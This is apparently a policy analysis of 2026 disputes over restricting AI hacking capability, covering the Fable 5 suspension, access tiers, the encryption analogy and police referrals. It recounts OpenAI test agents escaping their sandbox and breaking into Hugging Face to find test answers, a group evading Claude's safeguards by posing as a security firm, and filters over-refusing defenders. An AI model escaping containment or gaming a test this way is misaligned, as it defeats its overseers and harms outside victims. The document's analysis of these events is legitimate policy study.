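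The three parties explained the order differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow, essentially a matter of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

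Officials said in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a swift fix or pause would have prevented the order, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, S&P Global (2026) reported.

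Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

The government had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to use the earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off that company's access when asked. SK Telecom, the company named in some news reports, denied having links to China.

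The government therefore had two separate worries, and neither justified the whole order. Doubts about who was on the partner list were a reason to restrict Mythos 5, but they had nothing to do with whether Fable 5's filters worked. The bypass of those filters was a reason to restrict Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's approved users already had the filters lifted.

#### Did the bypass add any risk?

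The bypass seems to have added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models found the same flaws. All eight models it tested also produced the same exploit code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. This evidence comes from one side, because Anthropic ran the tests and chose to show Moussouris the report, though neither Amazon nor the government has published anything to contradict it.

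A better argument for the government is that the bypass was a warning. If Amazon's researchers could get round the filters within days, somebody might soon find a way to unlock everything the model could do. *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, from CyberScoop, says the report of the bypass convinced officials that more serious ones were close. That would have been a fair reason to pause the release and run more tests, but it is a poor reason for a rule based on nationality, which treated British hospitals the same as Russian spies and would have left American criminals with access.

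Anthropic had helped create the alarm. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it. Girnus also compared the situation to the limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s.

Nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the order by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter said the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The loss was probably smaller than this suggests. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so the approved partners should have kept Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered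 comparable to Mythos 5 or somewhat weaker. Other defenders lost only Fable 5, whose filters already blocked much of their security work. The stronger objection came from the letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who feared the precedent would lead American companies to stop building models that could do defensive research at all.

The order also rested on doubtful law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries and then applied it to all foreigners. Someone who sends questions to a hosted model receives answers, not the model itself, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the order on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The company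 Legion Legaltech sued five days later.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In between, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It admitted that the filter would also stop more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and by its own evidence attackers could get what the filter blocked from many other models. The government gained more from Anthropic's promise of earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing before release.

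### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July a filter's mistakes mattered in a real attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, detected an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

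After closing the way in, the staff wanted to use AI to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading hosted models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. It did in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

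Opponents of restrictions immediately cited the case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew who was behind the attack.

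The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with the filters that protect its public services switched off and the models' usual refusals reduced. The test was supposed to run without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that a research model the company had never meant to release was mainly responsible, and called the incident a "warning shot".

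#### What the case shows about false positives

The filters treated Hugging Face as an attacker when it was a victim asking for help. Other defenders have had the same problem. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, refused a request from a user who was studying a worm that attacked Claude Code.

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It says that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch. Real attackers are rare, so most of those sessions were probably innocent, just as most images flagged by a classifier would be.

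That might still be acceptable, because an innocent user of Fable 5 usually gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, whereas an Apple customer whom a scanner wrongly flagged could have faced a police report. But the harm also depends on when the mistake happens, and a refusal could delay a team responding to an intrusion by hours. Hugging Face had the computers and skill to run a large model itself, but few hospitals could do the same.

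#### What it does not show about attack tools

CEPA concluded from the case that AI defence can match AI attack if "guardrails" do not get in the way. But the attack happened because OpenAI had removed the guardrails from its own models. The defence was not a complete success either, since the agents had taken credentials before Hugging Face stopped them.

The staff needed a model to read a record of an attack that had already happened, not to help them break into anything. A provider could allow that and still refuse to write exploits, or it could verify the customer's identity. OpenAI took the second approach after the damage was done, adding Hugging Face to the scheme that gives approved defenders fewer refusals.

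Sacks's principle is a form of the marginal-risk argument, and it is sound for tasks that open-weight models already do well, such as reading attack logs and, apparently, the work in Amazon's report. It gives no reason to unlock what only the newest models can do, such as finding and linking several unknown flaws without human help. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

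The case is more awkward for people who want to ban Chinese models in the United States. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that such a ban would have denied an American company the tool it used to investigate an attack by another American company's agents. Another open-weight model might have worked, but it would be risky to have to find that out during an intrusion.

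### Hospitals, banks and volunteers

People cite hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain free software as sympathetic cases both for restricting these models and for opening them up. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it mentioned hospitals whose patients might die in an attack, a reason to withhold the model, and the software that stores medical records, a reason to let defenders use it.

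Attacks on hospitals are an argument for restriction. The harm is real, and Anthropic estimates that cybercrime of all kinds may cost about $500 billion a year. It is harder to say whether a given model adds to that harm, because criminals broke into hospitals long before Mythos existed. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told *Fortune* that he had used an ordinary Claude model in a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine", meaning to lock up its files as an extortionist would. A stronger model mainly lets people attack through unknown flaws that they could not have found themselves. Restricting a hosted model would prevent some of these attacks until rivals catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

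Hospitals are a weaker argument for open access. Their staff rarely write the software they depend on, so few of them could use the model to repair a flaw in their records system, but the company that sells the system could. Giving that company access protects thousands of hospitals without giving the model to the public. Anthropic included healthcare organisations and software suppliers in its June expansion for this reason, choosing partners whose failure would do the most damage. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

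The same reasoning applies to banks. JPMorganChase had access from the first day, and smaller banks mostly rely on suppliers. Bessent's fear for the financial system was a good reason to keep the strongest tools from criminals. But the June order applied to every foreign user, so it also cut off any foreign bank that was using Fable 5 to improve its software. American banks do business with those banks.

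The best argument for wider access is the volunteers who maintain free software. Companies around the world build FFmpeg into their products, but many free programs like it have no large security department. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and invited maintainers to apply for access. But it also reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and that the slow part is now checking, reporting and patching them. A volunteer with 50 unread reports gains little from a tool that finds 50 more. Mythos can help by writing patches too, but someone who understands the program still has to check them.

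Holding back a strong model therefore protects people only if suppliers and volunteers repair most of the flaws before attackers have an equally good one. Otherwise it just postpones the attacks. The policy also holds back attackers who cannot yet get such a model, but in the long run, as Edgard Capdevielle of Nozomi Networks told SC Media, "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

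### Access by tier

Anthropic and OpenAI now sort users into tiers and refuse fewer requests from those who prove more about themselves. OpenAI began its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic opened three tiers in October and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's late-2026 help page for its scheme, now called Daybreak.

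| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | What the company looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Photo ID or business registration, the work, login security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks, controlled devices and a professional record |
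| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, studying malicious software, responding to attacks | Adults, companies and governments | Identity, intended use and risk |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised tests, research on flaws | Approved organisations | The same factors, with separate approval for the strongest specialised model |

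In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton compares Anthropic's checks to the ones banks make on new customers. Like a bank, Anthropic also monitors what people do after it approves them. It generally requires approved users to let it keep their data for a time so that it can look for misuse.

Tiered access is a better answer to the Hugging Face problem than removing the filters or keeping them for everyone. Defense Access covers the kind of log analysis that the filters blocked, and it reaches far more people than Project Glasswing did. In April only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model, but by December an individual with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use one. Companies still have to apply before they need access, because Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days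 and on Red Team Access within two weeks, and the agents spread through Hugging Face in a weekend.

Independent researchers are the most obvious people left out, because neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers. Yet outsiders working alone find many serious flaws. OpenAI's newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard refusals for users with Daybreak Blue, so individuals get no extra help from it. Small security firms can apply for Red Team Access, but those without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

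In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, spies or the police. These precautions are sensible after the dispute over the South Korean company, but they could also exclude a hospital's honest security contractor because of the country the contractor works in.

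Refused applicants can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The company objected in June that the government's order did not follow a transparent process set out in law, but its own scheme does not follow one either. A business may normally choose its customers, but if these models become as important to security as Anthropic says, a hospital supplier that loses access should be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

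### Biologists behind the filter

Anthropic's filters also redirect most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Its earlier filters blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it was no longer certain those filters were enough, because it had reason to worry about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems.

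Anthropic's example concerned adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished designs from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The Mythos models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest such trait to predict, so the test is limited evidence of the benefit or the danger.

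The scientist working on a gene therapy is as sympathetic as the volunteer programmer, but the case for caution is stronger in biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and give to people. That supports strict limits on work that could make viruses more dangerous, but not blocking most of biology. Anthropic conceded this when it described the broad filter as a temporary measure that let it release the model sooner. When the filter blocks a student's question about enzymes, the student still gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, but the gene-therapy researcher loses the ability that made the new model worth using.

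When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to lift the biology filters for a few researchers from life-science organisations and add more researchers later. A scientist outside those organisations would have to keep using the weaker model in the meantime.

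## Is a dangerous AI capability like strong encryption?

The order against Fable 5 and the filters that blocked Hugging Face reminded many people of the 1990s debate over encryption. Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency, made the comparison most fully in *America Should Out-Open China* (Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper, 2026). The group wrote that criminals and hostile states were never going to use the Clipper chip, because they could already get strong encryption elsewhere. It thought filters on AI models repeated the mistake, and called safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire". R Street, a free-market think tank, argues in *Model Panic* that restricting one company's model affects who can easily use that model but does not control the capability.

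Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, recalled buying a T-shirt in Sri Lanka 25 years earlier with the source code of an encryption program printed on the back. The programmers had written the program in Germany because American law would have treated it as a weapon. Weeraman argued that strong encryption was already available abroad, so the American rules bound only American sellers and their foreign customers.

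The comparison rests on three claims:

1. Software is so easy to copy that no limit can keep it from criminals and hostile states.
2. A limit therefore binds only people who obey the law.
3. Defenders end up with worse tools than attackers, which leaves everyone less safe.

By the late 1990s all three were largely true of encryption. Whether they are true of an AI model depends mostly on where it runs and how soon someone publishes an equally good one.

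### What it takes to make a copy

One engineer wrote PGP, and anyone with a copy had the whole program. A leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computation to train, so only a few companies can make one and a government can easily find them. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues replied that the internet also needed huge investment in cables and data centres, yet its basic protocols stayed open. That is a good answer to people who doubt that anyone would pay for open models, but it does not show that governments would be unable to control the companies that make them.

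Catching up costs much less than leading. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each model and combines many tests into one score. The data behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) include these three:

| Model | Access | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Hosted | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
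| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Hosted | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, China) | Open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about six months later with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. The scores are too close to rank the three models. Epoch AI calls its estimates for the two American models speculative, but error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in computation.

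Some of the saving may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) adds that Anthropic had caught three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A rival can therefore learn a good deal from a hosted model without getting its weights. But the provider can look for such accounts and close them, while nobody could have taken back the code on Weeraman's T-shirt.

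### How long the delay lasts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models trail hosted ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

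Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on Epoch AI's own hacking score. Edwards and Emberson found an average delay of four months in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the hosted models in early December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Public tests may overstate how good the open models are, since developers can train on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a delay of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones.

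In December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, had reached the capability level covered by the June export order. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its approved partners and slightly sooner than Anthropic had forecast.

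R Street had declared much earlier that the restrictions on access to Mythos had failed, because within weeks of the April announcement two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, had got comparable results on the same programs with older open models. But it is much easier to find a flaw in a program once somebody has announced that there is one. When CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, it still found the model significantly less capable at hacking than the best hosted American models. R Street was right that the capability would spread, but the restrictions worked for months.

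### Is a delay of months worth having?

Delaying strong encryption helped American agencies read foreign traffic for a while, but its main lasting effect was weak keys in old software. A delay can do lasting good when the technology is an attack tool, because the flaws people fix in the meantime stay fixed.

How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose a new model finds 10,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 10 per cent of the remaining ones each month. If an equally good open model appears five months later, about 5,900 flaws are left. If defenders fixed 20 per cent a month instead, about 3,300 would be left. Extending the delay to ten months at the slower rate would leave about 3,500. In this example, doubling the speed of repair does about as much good as doubling the delay, and it doesn't require restricting anyone.

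A fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw is and open-source projects often publish it before most users receive it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. So the delay is useful only if updates reach users before it ends.

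Defenders and attackers may not gain equally even then. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Lambert (2026) reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious flaws came to light in October. Lambert thought the risks of AI had begun to materialise, but saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

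Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by a blogger who worries about AI takeover, argues that a limit is worth fighting for in advance only if waiting for the first disaster would be too late. The essay says hacking doesn't meet that test, because it expects governments to ban open weights after one very costly attack. But such a ban would only stop later models, and the one used in the attack would remain on thousands of private computers. That may be tolerable for hacking, since defenders can repair the flaws, but it is much less so for biology. The essay acknowledges that AI might go from doubling the deadliness of a biological attack to multiplying it a thousandfold before anybody tried one and gave a warning.

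### Protecting yourself and attacking others

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A woman who hides her messages from a violent husband puts nobody else's computer at risk. Encryption can harm others by hiding evidence, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but they need a different tool to break into the victims' computers. An AI model that finds and exploits software flaws can be that tool, and the people it is used against never agreed to the risk.

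Van Valkenburgh and colleagues concede that open AI will help criminals as well as dissidents, but they think concentrated power is more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates". This argument is strong for encryption, which mostly stops governments from reading messages. For attack tools, its strength depends on how much damage a few people can do, which increases as the models improve.

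The comparison with Clipper also overlooks that a stored key weakens security for everyone who uses the system, because a thief or corrupt official who gets it can read messages from people nobody suspects. When an AI provider refuses to write an attack program for one customer, everyone else's computers are as safe as before. A filtered model is more like the "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, a weaker version for certain customers that ended up harming other people too. A filter can also harm others. If it turns away a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, a flaw may survive in every copy. This is a reason to recognise defenders more reliably, not to stop refusing intruders.

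Some attackers use hosted models, so limits on those models do constrain them. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed the Chinese state was backing used Claude Code against about 30 companies and public bodies, and the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. The article concludes that no export rule could have distinguished the group from a real security firm. But an identity check might have exposed the lie, and Anthropic could see what the group was doing on its service. A group can now avoid that risk of exposure by running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines.

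The same article mentions a closer precedent for AI hacking tools than encryption. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on "intrusion software". Attack tools are hard to define without including the tools used to stop attacks, and the definitions were so vague that they covered honest security testing. After protests, the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule.

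### Did freeing encryption build online commerce?

People who use the comparison often assume that freeing encryption made the internet what it is. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues say that America won the internet era by keeping systems such as cryptography open. In a 2024 talk, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal app, also argued that the huge growth of online commerce and corporate databases "would not have been possible" without strong encryption, but concluded that freeing encryption had helped to bring about mass surveillance by companies.

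Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government over the export rules, disputed this in October 2024 on his blog, cr.yp.to. Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the rules were still in force and about 95 per cent of encrypted web connections were limited to 512-bit RSA, a weak form of public-key encryption. Facebook reached half a billion users by 2010, when connections to it were reportedly unencrypted. Corporate surveillance also began before the dispute, since credit-reporting and marketing companies were building files on people in the 1960s.

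Bernstein's figures show that commerce could take off with weak encryption, but not whether it would have kept growing for another twenty years as weak keys became easier to break. Bernstein answers that other security holes were already easier to exploit in 1999, and that attacks have never stopped people shopping online. That seems right for the 1990s and plausible for later years.

On this account, the export rules mainly made people less secure and caused little loss of trade. The history of encryption is therefore poor evidence that limits on AI would stifle an industry, or that publishing model weights would create one. It is better evidence that weakening a protective tool exposes people to attack, which applies to AI models to the extent that people use them for protection.

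### Do limits on AI bring surveillance back?

Defenders of encryption wanted to keep governments and companies from watching people. Some of them oppose limits on AI for the same reason, because a provider that refuses certain people must identify everyone who asks and keep records to catch those who lie. Stout wants providers to do the policing because they can see new accounts, payments, disguised connections and patterns in what people ask. That is a good reason to give them the job, but it also means they would know all of this about their customers.

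The problem is worse for open-weight models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a controlled model, which would end open access. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, accept a similar restriction in the future, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. To enforce a ban on possessing a model, a government would have to search private computers for the files. Hashes could identify exact copies, but a little further training would change the file. To find altered copies, the police would need to monitor what people's computers were doing, which would be more intrusive than scanning for known abuse images.

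Supporters of limits can answer that narrow ones need very little surveillance. Testing a model before release requires no information about its users, and counting the chips in a few large data centres does not reveal what anybody types. If 100 million people use a service and only the 200,000 who apply for its hacking tools must show an identity document (invented figures), 99.8 per cent of users never have to. Filters do examine everybody's requests, but a hosted service already has to process a request to answer it, so filtering does not give it access to a conversation it could not otherwise read. The service decides separately what to keep and whom to tell.

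I find no fault in that answer as long as the limits stay narrow, but there is pressure to widen them.

The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year. A rule that covers only data centres will therefore eventually stop working unless it is extended to home computers.

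*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments monitor AI chips. It would also prohibit some research, because better methods could make fewer chips sufficient, and it leaves room to restrict work on other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired systems. Critics of scanning usually have to predict that its scope will expand, but this proposal includes the expansion in its text. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends safeguards for controls built into chips, including consent from several countries before use, public logs, independent audits and expiry dates. The expiry date matters most because it forces a government to admit when a limit has stopped working instead of extending the surveillance to save it.

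Another problem with licences is the discretion they give officials. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. The 1999 ruling for Bernstein treated source code as a way of explaining ideas, which is a poor description of weights, since nobody can read billions of numbers. But the ruling also objected to officials' discretion, and that objection applies well to the June order against Anthropic.

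### Hosted models, published weights and computing power

Hosted models can be controlled, contrary to one argument against limits, since one letter from the Commerce Department took two of them off the market in an evening. The claim that limits hurt defenders and the warning about foreign customers are both partly right. R Street notes that GLM-5.2 came out the day after the order, and argues that the 18-day shutdown pushed users towards Chinese models, but doesn't count how many switched. A refusal is easiest to justify while no open model can do the same thing. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's tests, filters that withhold abilities at that level protect fewer people than they did in June. They still stop careless and unskilled people, who may not be able to run a very large model themselves.

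Once an open-weight model's weights are public, the comparison with encryption holds almost completely, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that taking a model off websites still hinders many casual wrongdoers. American law mostly does not try to control published weights. Stout explains that freely published software generally falls outside the export rules, and that the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials. Limits are most useful before release, and only the government of the developer's country can easily impose them. Just Security warned in August 2026 that shutting down American open models would lead people around the world to use Chinese ones.

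But any country with a competent programmer could produce encryption, while the strongest open models come from a few companies, mostly Chinese. An agreement between two or three governments could therefore slow the release of these models, though no agreement could have slowed encryption. R Street reports that Beijing already seems to be considering limits on foreign access to its best models. Until governments reach such an agreement, an American ban on publishing models would hurt American researchers and companies a good deal and do little to stop attackers. An August article in Tech Policy Press took a sensible middle position, rejecting a ban but calling for open developers to be required to reduce foreseeable risks.

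Computing power has no real counterpart in the encryption dispute, because PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. Advanced chips are physical objects that few factories can make, and even the Foreign Policy In Focus article accepts that limits on chip-making machines have slowed China. But the controls can be evaded. Kratsios said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Stout cites a study of a 2007 American export rule, which found that the rule cut China's imports of the targeted goods at first but also led Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the same technologies.

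Chip controls can delay the training of new models, but they do nothing about models that already exist. A rule covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have included Grok 4 but missed GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which scored at least as well. Regulators who want to limit a dangerous ability would have to test for that ability, and use training computation only to decide which models to test first.

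## Should AI companies watch conversations and report users to the police?

Police who wanted to read encrypted messages had to ask companies for access. The provider of a hosted AI model can usually access users' conversations already, so it has to decide when to look at them and whom to tell about what it finds.

### How a conversation reaches the police

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, a worrying conversation can go through four stages:

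1. Software checks what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, and hash matching.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context and judge whether the user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence.
3. OpenAI closes the accounts of serious offenders and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.
4. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation. If OpenAI finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it tells the police.

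The last stage covers only danger to other people. ChatGPT gives people who talk about suicide the details of crisis services. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without showing them the conversation. Google and Anthropic also look for abuse images and reserve the right to disclose user data to prevent serious harm.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the police acted on any of the referrals. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

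Reports of abuse material are far more common than police referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. The quarterly average was about 300 times the number of police referrals in the following quarter. Several reports can concern the same user or picture.

The police also approach OpenAI, and they do so more and more often:

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
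|---|---|---|
| For account data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received in late 2025, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anyone with a court's backing can ask a company for conversations it has kept. In 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence.

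### What American law requires

American providers must report the CSAM they find but do not have to look for it. No general federal law requires them to report threats of violence, but the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to contact the police if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government and its agents, so judges care whether a company chose to search. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC counted as part of the government and had therefore carried out a search when it opened e-mail attachments that AOL had not examined. In 2021 another appeals court ruled that the police had needed a warrant to open pictures that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have allowed similar evidence. OpenAI's use of human reviewers probably makes its referrals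 easier to defend, because an employee has already read what the police receive.

A law that made companies monitor conversations for threats would therefore face the same objection as compulsory photo scanning. A duty to report only threats they already know about would probably avoid that objection, but it would reward companies for not looking. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a duty to report clear threats, with independent experts deciding difficult cases. It concedes that such a law might not have settled what to do in Tumbler Ridge.

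### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured.

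OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) told the Canadian government that the system had flagged the conversations several times, that employees had debated whether to tell the police, and that the company's leaders had decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI told reporters it had seen no credible or imminent planning, and that it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after learning of the shooting.

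Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. She also said that OpenAI no longer required a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before referring them to the police, and that it would have reported the June account under the new criteria. OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

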